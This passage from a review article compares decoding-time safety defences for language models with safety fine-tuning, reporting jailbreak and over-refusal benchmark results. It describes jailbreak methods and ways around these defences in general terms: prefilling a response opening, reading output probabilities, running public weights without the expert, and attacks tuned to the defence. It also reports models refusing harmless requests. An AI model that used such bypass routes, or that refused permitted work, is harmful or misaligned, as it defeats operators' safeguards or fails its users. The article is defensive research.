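Three of the four targets in the SecDecoding tests were "uncensored" models, which other developers had trained to stop refusing. They are closer than ordinary chat models to a capable model with no safety training. The table gives the average success rate over seven kinds of attack.

| Target | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
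| Qwen2 72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

SafeDecoding did badly on the two largest models. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) attributes this to the method needing a target that is already fairly safe. Its expert is a copy of the target trained on the target's own refusals, and an uncensored model produces few of them. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation, because Dolphin, the model their defence protected least, is also uncensored. But Wang, Liu and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to tune SafeDecoding's settings thoroughly, so the comparison may understate how well it works.

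Results for the standard, safety-trained version of Qwen2 72B allow a rough comparison between combination and fine-tuning. Averaged over the six kinds of attack that appear in both sets of results, the uncensored model failed 87% of the time alone and 7% of the time with SecDecoding. The standard model, with no added defence, failed 10% of the time. A pair of small models therefore gave the uncensored model about as much protection as the developers' training gave the standard one.

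This is the most favourable result for replacement in any of the four papers, but the test was fairly easy. The team reused attack prompts made for the 7-billion-parameter model, so nobody had optimised them against either large model. They also checked only the first 32 tokens of each response for refusal phrases, so they would have missed a response that complied later. On another set of jailbreaks shared online, SecDecoding failed 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the target.

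The loss of quality varied by model. Qwen2 7B's scores barely changed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, fell from 51.9% to 43.2% for the smaller Llama model and from 66.2% to 54.4% for the larger one. SafeDecoding appeared to succeed on Llama 3 8B, but it reduced quality much more. The model's score on a four-option general knowledge exam fell from 64.3% to 23.4%, which is no better than guessing.

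Wang, Liu and colleagues also report success with GPT-3.5, a closed model. In their table, the GPT-3.5 figures for SecDecoding, no defence and two other defences are identical to those for Qwen2 7B on all five attacks. This looks like a copying error, so the table is not good evidence that the method works on closed models.

### Subtracting a harmful model

*SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) first adds a vector to the target's internal activity, moving it towards the state that examples of safe answers produce. It then uses an anti-expert, a model fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, but no safety expert. For each token, the sampler takes the larger of the target's and the anti-expert's probabilities, rescales these values to sum to one, and subtracts 0.99 times the result from the target's probability. The lowest scores go to tokens that are much more probable under the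 anti-expert than under the target.

On Llama 2 7B chat, five kinds of jailbreak succeeded 29% to 52% of the time without the defence and 0% to 7% with it. On a second set of questions, HarmEval, they succeeded 46% to 68% of the time without the defence and 0% to 2% with it. The second result deserves less weight because Banerjee and colleagues used HarmEval to build both the harmful model and the safe examples.

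The jailbreak tests covered only Llama 2. Harmful questions put directly to Mistral 7B succeeded 35% to 72% of the time across six datasets without the defence, and still succeeded 22% to 48% of the time with it. On Llama 2, subtracting the harmful model accounted for most of the improvement, and the vector alone left failure rates of up to 46%. General knowledge and maths scores stayed within about half a point of the originals for both models.

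### How far the results agree

Several teams compared SafeDecoding with their own methods. *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a defence that changes a network's internal activity. Four teams attacked the same model, Llama 2 7B chat, using some of the same methods. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate without and then with SafeDecoding.

| Attack | Xu and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues | Wang, Zhu and Cheng | Wu and colleagues |
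|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32% → 0% | 37% → 13% | 20% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| PAIR | 18% → 4% | 52% → 10% | 4% → 4% | 2% → 0% |
| DeepInception | 10% → 0% | 29% → 8% | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The success rate of PAIR attacks on the undefended model ranges from 2% to 52% across papers, so differences in prompts, settings and judging can matter more than the defence. Success rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. Within each paper, SafeDecoding reduced the success rate or left it unchanged, which is better evidence that it helps against these attacks.

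The defence's effect on response quality is less certain. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score by 1%, while Wu and colleagues found a 7% loss. Wu and colleagues also found that attacks on Vicuna had success rates of up to 18% with the defence in place.

Average success rates can also hide gaps in protection. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) found that safety fine-tuning generally made models safer overall, but most of the models still failed in particular categories, especially adult content.

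Estimates of needless refusals vary even more. On XSTest, the test for excessive refusals, Llama 2 with no defence refused 20% of the harmless prompts, as judged by a language model. When Llama 2 used SafeDecoding, Wang, Zhu and Cheng measured 28% with the same judge but 66% by searching for refusal phrases. Banerjee and colleagues report 80%, but they don't clearly describe how they counted refusals. Wang, Zhu and Cheng's own method raised the judged rate only to 21%, while direct fine-tuning raised it to 30%.

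### A bound on needless changes

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, derived a limit on how often a defence alters an answer that was already safe. Their method replaces the safety expert with a classifier. At each token, the classifier estimates a value V, the probability that the response will turn out safe if the target finishes it alone. The sampler removes every candidate token whose value is below a threshold *c* and rescales the rest. If *p* is the probability that the target answers a given prompt safely, then

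Share of safe responses altered ≤ c/(1 − c) · average of (1 − p)/p

The average is over prompts that received safe responses. If *p* is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 alters at most 11% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.1 alters at most 1.2%.

The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, as the target writes. Among responses that end safely, these odds stay constant on average from one token to the next. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in *k* chance of ever reaching *k* times its starting value. The odds start at (1 − p)/p, and the filter intervenes only if they rise above (1 − c)/c. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the bound for a single prompt.

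Einbinder and colleagues also prove that filtering never makes the target less safe on average, and that the filtered response is safe with probability at least *c*. The second guarantee is weak at the thresholds that best protect ordinary answers. When *c* is 0.1, for example, the guaranteed probability of a safe response is only 10%.

Both guarantees assume exact values, but a trained classifier gives only estimates. The team restores the limit on needless changes by adjusting the threshold on a separate set of safe responses. The limit then holds for prompts like those in the set, and it is reasonable to assume that ordinary users send such prompts. The adjustment does not stop an attacker from finding a prompt that makes the classifier rate harmful text as safe.

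A filter has an advantage over reweighting when the value estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose each estimated value V could be off by 0.1. Multiplying each token's probability by e^(10V), a common form of reweighting, could then shift up to 46% of the next-token probability to the wrong tokens. The filter's output would change only if some token's value was within 0.1 of the threshold.

### Weak points in the arithmetic

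A safety expert can protect only where its probabilities differ from those of the model it is compared with. In SafeDecoding, if the expert and the target assign the same probabilities, the formula returns the target's. In the ratio rule, the correction disappears wherever the expert and anti-expert assign the same probabilities. If an input leads both models to the same harmful response, the method therefore does not correct it. This is most likely when the expert is a copy of the target and shares its faults, or when it is too small to detect the harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues list the small models' limited ability as a key limitation of their method.

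*CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, points out that ratios and differences also don't show whether the expert is confident and informative. One result is that the ratio rule has no veto, so a token to which both small models give almost no probability can still gain weight.

Extrapolation can produce compliance even when both models favor refusal. Suppose the target refuses a request with probability 0.9 and the expert with probability 0.7. SafeDecoding's formula gives refusal a score of 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.3 and compliance a score of 0.7, so the sampler complies. This should be rare because the expert is normally the more cautious model, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

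A similar failure can occur when the models refuse in different words. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw this when a Llama pair guided a Qwen model. The pair favoured one refusal phrase and the Qwen model another, so combining them occasionally lowered the probability of both phrases and let an unsafe token rank higher.

Combining models also protects a response only while the combination lasts. SafeDecoding stops combining models after two tokens, and SecDecoding has almost no influence after 100. If a response turns harmful later, only the target's own training can stop it. Guiding the whole response avoids this gap, but it requires an expert that can still detect harm in the middle of a long answer, and it gives a weak expert more chances to damage a good answer.

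Disagreement can be a problem on harmless requests too. If the expert responds to a harmless input as if it were harmful, a combined model can refuse, and consensus sampling or VALID can abstain. Where the small expert also drafts tokens, disagreement slows the output because the sampler rejects more drafts. Without drafting, SecDecoding ran Llama 3 70B at about a third of its normal speed. These effects matter if a stranger can influence the model's input, for example through a web page that a user asks it to summarise.

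Part of a safety-trained model's tendency to refuse may not depend on the input. Tran and colleagues found that safety training raised the scores of refusal tokens even when the prompt was random tokens. If this bias added 0.3 to the logit of "Sorry", the ratio rule would multiply that token's weight by 1.35 on every request at a guidance strength of 1, and by 20 at a strength of 10. SecDecoding reduces the guidance strength when the small models nearly agree, which should limit the problem. Tran and colleagues instead estimate the bias from random prompts and subtract it.

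### What the attacker can reach

A combination of models has the best chance of matching fine-tuned safety when users see only text. A user then has to find a prompt that gets past the whole combined system. The operator decides which models run and at what strength, and can limit how often someone tries. But some services let users supply the beginning of a response, which is enough to bypass a defence that works only on the opening.

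An attacker who can see the system's probabilities learns much more than one who sees only its text. A refusal reads the same whether the system gave it a probability of 51% or 99.9%, but an attacker with the probabilities can tell how close the system was to complying. If the target is a public model, the attacker can also detect the expert's influence by comparing the combined probabilities with the target's own. Operators can prevent this by returning only text.

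Someone who holds the target's weights can run the model without the expert, so the combination offers no protection once the weights are public or stolen, however well it performed in tests. Fine-tuned safety is part of the weights, so removing it takes further work. That protection is still limited, because people have successfully removed it from models, including the uncensored ones in the SecDecoding tests.

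The 2026 survey *Beyond Tokens* covers methods of adjusting output probabilities. These methods can also be used to make a model less safe, since the arithmetic is the same whichever of the combined models is the safe one.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the four teams tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it and adapted to it. They mostly used prompts that others had published or that they had optimised against an undefended model. Such tests show whether existing attacks still work, but a new defence can stop an old attack only because the attack was designed for a different target. Xu and colleagues think attackers may find ways around SafeDecoding, and they propose randomly varying its strength and the number of steered tokens, though they did not test this.

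The trials in which the response already begins with harmful text come closest to an informed attack. They target a known weakness of chat models, the concentration of safety training in the first few tokens of a response. SafeDecoding relies on those tokens too, and it lost almost all its protection. Wang, Zhu and Cheng's method did much better, but they had trained its expert for exactly this situation.

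Wu and colleagues did run an adaptive test, though only of SafeInt. They let two automated attacks optimise their prompts directly against Vicuna with the defence running. GPT-4o mini classified none of the attacks as successful on one set of requests and at most 6% on another. A combined model could be tested the same way, with the attack optimising against the final probabilities instead of the target model's. The test would need more prompts than are usual in this research. Many of the success rates come from only 50 attempts, and even if all 50 fail, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

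## Experiments: using combination and fine-tuning together

Developers can also apply both methods to the same model. Combining models can help them choose a training setting, give a new model something to imitate, strengthen a model after training, or add refusals to a specialist model. These uses also show how much the effects of the two methods overlap, because a second method adds little if the first has already made the same change.

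### Searching for the right penalty

Developers usually choose the penalty β by training several models with different values and comparing them. Decoding-time realignment approximates those models using one trained model, so developers can try many values with less compute and retrain only at the most promising one.

Liu and colleagues used both methods on Zephyr-7B, whose developers had trained it using DPO with β = 0.1. They tested eleven guidance strengths (λ) from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench. The original setting, λ = 1, scored about as well as any other, and λ = 0.5 came close. Since λ = 0.5 stays nearer to the starting model, they expected it to preserve more skill at maths, which preference training often damages. They then retrained the model with β = 0.2, the penalty that λ = 0.5 approximates.

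| Zephyr-7B version | TruthfulQA | Maths word problems | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 43.6% | 36.5% | 59.8% |
| Trained at β = 0.1 | 57.5% | 12.7% | 59.2% |
| Trained at β = 0.2 | 54.7% | 30.0% | 61.6% |

The heavier penalty kept about 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA and recovered 73% of the loss in maths. The MT-Bench score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23. The search did not measure maths, so the choice of 0.5 also relied on the researchers' judgement.

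The search is less reliable above λ = 1. In their summarisation experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred than to the one they rejected. The results for realigned and retrained models were close at low λ but differed more as λ rose, even though an automatic judge rated the summaries they wrote similarly.

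A search also needs a test other than the reward used in training. With the reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, both raising λ and retraining increased the reward but made the summaries worse. A safety search that counted only refusals of harmful requests would likewise favour the strongest setting, so it would have to include harmless requests too.

### Training a model to imitate the combination

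In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the combined distribution as a teacher, so that only one model has to run for each token after training. At each position in a training text, they compute this distribution from a starting model and its aligned version. They then train a copy of the starting model, the student, to reduce the KL divergence from its own prediction to the teacher's. The product rule minimises the divergence in the same order, and this order suits safety here for the same reason.

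The experiment tested the length of reasoning, not safety. The starting model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the aligned version was DeepScaleR, which reasons more briefly and took 3,800 processor hours to train. The student trained for 200 steps, with 16 examples per step.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | 0% |
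| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.3% | 27.5% | 84.0% | 48% |
| Student, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |

At λ = 1.5, the student matched DeepScaleR with slightly shorter outputs. On AIME 2024, it answered 9 more of 240 attempts correctly, a lead that could be due to chance. Training the student took little compute only because DeepScaleR had already been trained.

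Zhu and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using a student trained at λ = 2 as the aligned model for the next round. If every student matched its teacher exactly, two rounds would be equivalent to λ = 4 and three rounds to λ = 8. Three rounds saved 60% of tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 14.6%, about half of what a single round achieved at λ = 10. Imitation errors therefore seem to accumulate over rounds.

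Training a student model to imitate the combination would put the expert's influence into the student's weights, so anyone who copied the student would also copy its safety protection. But this replaces one stage of training with another, since the result is a fine-tuned model. The student would also learn any errors the combination makes, including those caused by combining the models one token at a time.

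### Amplifying what preference training changed

Even perfect preference training leaves a model with some of its old habits. In the earlier refusal example with β = 0.5, the reward favours refusing, but the optimum still complies 55% of the time because the starting model complied 90% of the time. A sampler that always picks the likelier response would comply. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, look at what training changed instead. It multiplied the probability of refusing by 4.5 and that of complying by 0.61, so their method would refuse. At each token, it works as follows:

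1. Discard every token less than a tenth as probable as the tuned model's top choice.
2. Divide each remaining token's probability under the tuned model by its probability before preference training.
3. Output the token with the highest ratio.

This is the ratio rule at unlimited guidance strength, with a filter to prevent the incoherence that strong extrapolation causes.

Berdoz and colleagues tested alignment-aware decoding on four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and six preference datasets. They trained each model with DPO on a tenth of the data and scored its responses with separate reward models. Alignment-aware decoding earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage over the DPO-trained model's ordinary output was smallest on the dataset that includes judgements about harmlessness, where it won 60% to 63% of comparisons.

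The method also improved OLMo 2, a public model family whose developers had already applied DPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred the method's output to the tuned model's ordinary output 72% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 75% at 13 billion. In a test with a smaller model, human raters preferred the method's output 59% of the time. That test had 502 judgements spread over four comparisons. If they were split evenly, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true preference could be close to 50%.

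None of these tests counted harmful answers or needless refusals, and alignment-aware decoding might make needless refusals more common. Suppose that for a harmless question, preference training raises the probability of "Sorry" as the first token from 2% to 7% and lowers that of "Sure" from 65% to 60%, while other tokens stay the same. "Sorry" passes the filter and has the highest ratio, so alignment-aware decoding would always begin with it, while the tuned model would do so only 7% of the time.

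The outputs can also serve as training data. Berdoz and colleagues ran DPO again with each output as the preferred response and an ordinary sample as the rejected one. With only 10% of the original preference data, this nearly matched a model trained on all of it. On two further datasets, the better of two versions of this training won 62% and 63% of comparisons with the original model under ordinary decoding. A second round lowered the win rates to 50% and 38%. Repeated imitation of DeepScaleR also helped in the first round and did damage after that.

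### Adding refusals to specialist models

Training a model further on a subject such as medicine can weaken its refusals, even if the training examples are harmless. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) built AlignBeam to restore them with a small safety expert from any model family. Their expert was Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The method translates the expert's tokens into the specialist's vocabulary and steers only the start of the response:

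1. Both models read the request, and the expert lists its 50 most probable next tokens.
2. A program converts each token to text and then to the specialist's vocabulary. It drops any that would become several tokens, about 12% when the models come from different families.
3. The program averages the two models' probabilities for the remaining tokens and rescales them.
4. The three most probable tokens each begin a candidate response. The program extends each candidate to six tokens, always taking the most probable combined token.
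5. The specialist finishes all three candidates alone.
6. A small language model, the judge, scores each candidate for harm from 1 to 5, and the program returns the safest.

The average in step 3 is the sum rule applied only to tokens on the expert's list, so no other token can appear. A compliant token on the list can still appear. In the earlier three-token example, "Sure" would begin one of the candidates, and the judge would have to reject that candidate.

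In practice, the judge mattered less than this suggests. When Chawla and colleagues removed it and returned the candidate with the highest combined score, refusals of harmful requests rose slightly in most cases. Refusals on XSTest rose from 40% to 46%, so the judge mainly made the system less cautious.

The table shows the share of responses judged safe, without and then with AlignBeam. WildJailbreak hides harmful requests in longer prompts.

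| Specialist | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 59% → 99% | 35% → 89% | 23% → 27% |
| Finance, 8B | 79% → 98% | 64% → 91% | 43% → 41% |
| Maths, 7B | 47% → 91% | 42% → 85% | 19% → 26% |

The gains almost disappear on WildJailbreak. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the short steered opening, since harmful content can appear after it. The maths model had a related problem when only six tokens were steered, because it would refuse and then give the harmful answer. They extended its steered opening to 20 tokens, which reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

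It is unclear how much of this restores lost safety, because the maths model had never learned to refuse and the other two specialists were no less safe on AdvBench than an untuned Llama 3.1 8B.

### A base model against its fine-tuned version

Chawla and colleagues also applied AlignBeam to that untuned Llama model, which allows a direct comparison with the version its developers fine-tuned. The last column shows the results of applying AlignBeam to the fine-tuned version.

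| Responses judged safe | Base | Base with AlignBeam | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| HarmBench | 49.1% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HarmBench, with added context | 53.2% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9% | 74.3% | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5% | 30.1% | 62.2% | 52.0% |

The combination nearly matched fine-tuning on plain harmful requests but fell far behind on WildJailbreak. The base model's own figures overstate its safety, because the judges count incoherent text as safe. AlignBeam also raised the base model's refusal rate from 11% to 22% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

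A much simpler method did about as well. Chawla and colleagues began every response with "I cannot comply with that request because" and let the base model continue. The judges rated 99.0% of the resulting AdvBench responses and 91.6% of the HarmBench responses safe, and the model refused 24% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests. An expert with no safety training also produced two-thirds of AlignBeam's gain in AdvBench refusals. Therefore, a large part of the improvement on these tests doesn't depend on the expert's safety training.

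With three candidates, a response took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. A version with one candidate and no judge took about twice as long as the base model and kept roughly 80% of the gain.

### AlignBeam against proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning needs a shared vocabulary, so Chawla and colleagues compared the two methods within the Qwen family. They steered the base version of Qwen2.5 7B with experts of 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters.

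| Responses judged safe | Base | Proxy-tuning, 7B | AlignBeam, 7B | Proxy-tuning, 0.5B | AlignBeam, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 79.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% | 98.5% |
| HarmBench | 47.3% | 88.6% | 98.2% | 62.3% | 80.2% |
| HarmBench, with added context | 40.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 53.2% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 30.5% | 70.2% | 77.3% | 50.9% | 72.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 20.1% | 31.5% | 35.1% | 22.0% | 38.6% |

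AlignBeam's lead was much larger with the small expert. One likely reason is that AlignBeam excludes everything outside the expert's list, while proxy-tuning can only reweight the base model's choices by the difference that training made to a weak model. The small expert was also indiscriminate, and with it AlignBeam refused 63% of OR-Bench-Hard requests, compared with 41% with the large expert.

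On a newer base model, Qwen3 8B, AlignBeam beat proxy-tuning on five of six sets of harmful requests. The gap was widest on HarmBench with added context, where AlignBeam raised the share of safe responses by 25.8 percentage points and proxy-tuning raised it by 4.9. That set has only 62 prompts, so these gains correspond to 16 and 3 prompts.

The rule for combining probabilities may not explain the whole difference. AlignBeam gives its expert a two-line safety prompt, and in a separate test with Llama this prompt raised HarmBench refusals from 66.5% to 80.2%. If proxy-tuning ran without such a prompt, it was at a disadvantage.

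### Building the expert into the model

Averaging two models' weights avoids having to run both. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) describes MergeAlign, which blends the weight changes from specialist training with those from aligning a general version of the model, then adds the blend to the original weights. When the blend is half of each, the result is the plain average of the specialist and aligned models. The paper reports large safety gains for Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance, with little or no loss of expertise. An earlier version, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), reports safety scores for the merged models close to those of a strongly aligned model.

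Merging requires models of the same shape, so it cannot use a 1-billion-parameter expert to protect a 70-billion-parameter model. Merging also lacks the theoretical link to preference training, because averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their logits. Liu and colleagues got worse performance for Zephyr when they averaged weights instead of logits.

Adapters keep the expert separate but let it reuse the large model's computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attaches small networks that read a model's internal activity and produce their own logits. The sampler takes a weighted average of the two sets of logits, which is the product rule. One adapter is a small network that runs alongside the model, and another is a retrained copy of the model's last two layers. Another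 adapter classifies each request, and the safety adapter takes over only when the request looks unsafe.

The experiments started from a version of Zephyr-7B with no explicit safety training and compared the adapters with direct fine-tuning on the same preference data. StrongREJECT scores how useful a response is to someone making a harmful request, so a lower score is safer.

| Zephyr-7B version | MT-Bench | Knowledge exam | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench, safe |
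|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 | 15% |
| Fine-tuned for safety | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 | 66% |
| Small network and classifier | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 | 74% |
| Copied layers and classifier | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 | 55% |

The small network with the classifier was at least as safe as the fine-tuned model and kept more of the original model's ability, while adding less than 2% to the computation. Much of this result was due to the classifier, since without it the small network at its best setting lowered the StrongREJECT score by only 45%, compared with 93% for fine-tuning. An operator could use the same classifier to switch between the original and fine-tuned Zephyr, which would probably preserve ability just as well but would require keeping both models in memory.

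The small network also writes poorly by itself. StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless answers, so some of the apparent safety may come from bad writing, and a harmless request that the classifier flags by mistake may get a bad answer. An attacker only has to get a request past the classifier to reach a model with no safety training.

Zhu and colleagues put their adapter at the bottom of the model instead, as an extra copy of the first layer. The remaining layers then process the text both with and without the adapter, and the sampler combines the two sets of logits. This needs only one set of main weights but doubles the memory the model uses for the text so far. The adapter matched full DPO training on most single-turn tests. But with Qwen2.5 7B, the score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 before preference training to 6.70 with the adapter, and to 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu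 and colleagues attribute this drop to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations.

A model's base and aligned versions can also take turns writing parts of a response. Switch Generation does this with the aim of keeping strengths of the base model that tuning loses. The token-by-token switching between base and aligned Llama models described earlier recovered variety. The safety weakness is that the aligned model can influence the parts the base model writes only through the text before them.

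### When gains add up and when they cancel

Combination improves a tuned model most when training has used only part of the preference data's signal. Zhu and colleagues used combination to realign models they had already trained with DPO. At λ = 2, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, rose from 26% to 36% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 58% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Combining models at sampling time helps less after more thorough fine-tuning. Berdoz and colleagues mostly fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the advantage of alignment-aware decoding shrank. On the dataset with harmlessness judgements, alignment-aware decoding with all the weights trained lost to the ratio rule at a fixed, moderate strength in 65% to 70% of comparisons.

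The results also depend on how the model was trained. With models trained by PPO, alignment-aware decoding raised the average reward on two datasets but lowered it from 7.22 to 3.02 on a third. Berdoz and colleagues explain that their method depends on a relationship between the tuned and untuned probabilities that PPO does not preserve. This limits where the method can be used, since many developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

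Adding an outside expert can also weaken a model's existing defences. Adding AlignBeam to the fine-tuned Llama model slightly improved its Sorry-Bench score but lowered its WildJailbreak score by 10 points. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the mixing disrupts the larger model's processing of long prompts. They saw the same pattern after training this model further on wealth-management conversations. AlignBeam raised the share of safe responses on Sorry-Bench from 76% to 85%, slightly above the level before the extra training, but lowered it on WildJailbreak from 81% to 63%. A developer who adds a small expert to an aligned model therefore needs to test the combination on attacks that the model already resists, as well as on those that succeed.

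### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these results come from benchmarks and small human studies, not from services in public use. Krishna and colleagues work at Apple, but their summary on the company's research site mentions no product that uses the adapters. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, experimented with realignment on Google's PaLM 2. Companies need not disclose how they sample from their models, so these papers are weak evidence about whether any deployed system combines models.
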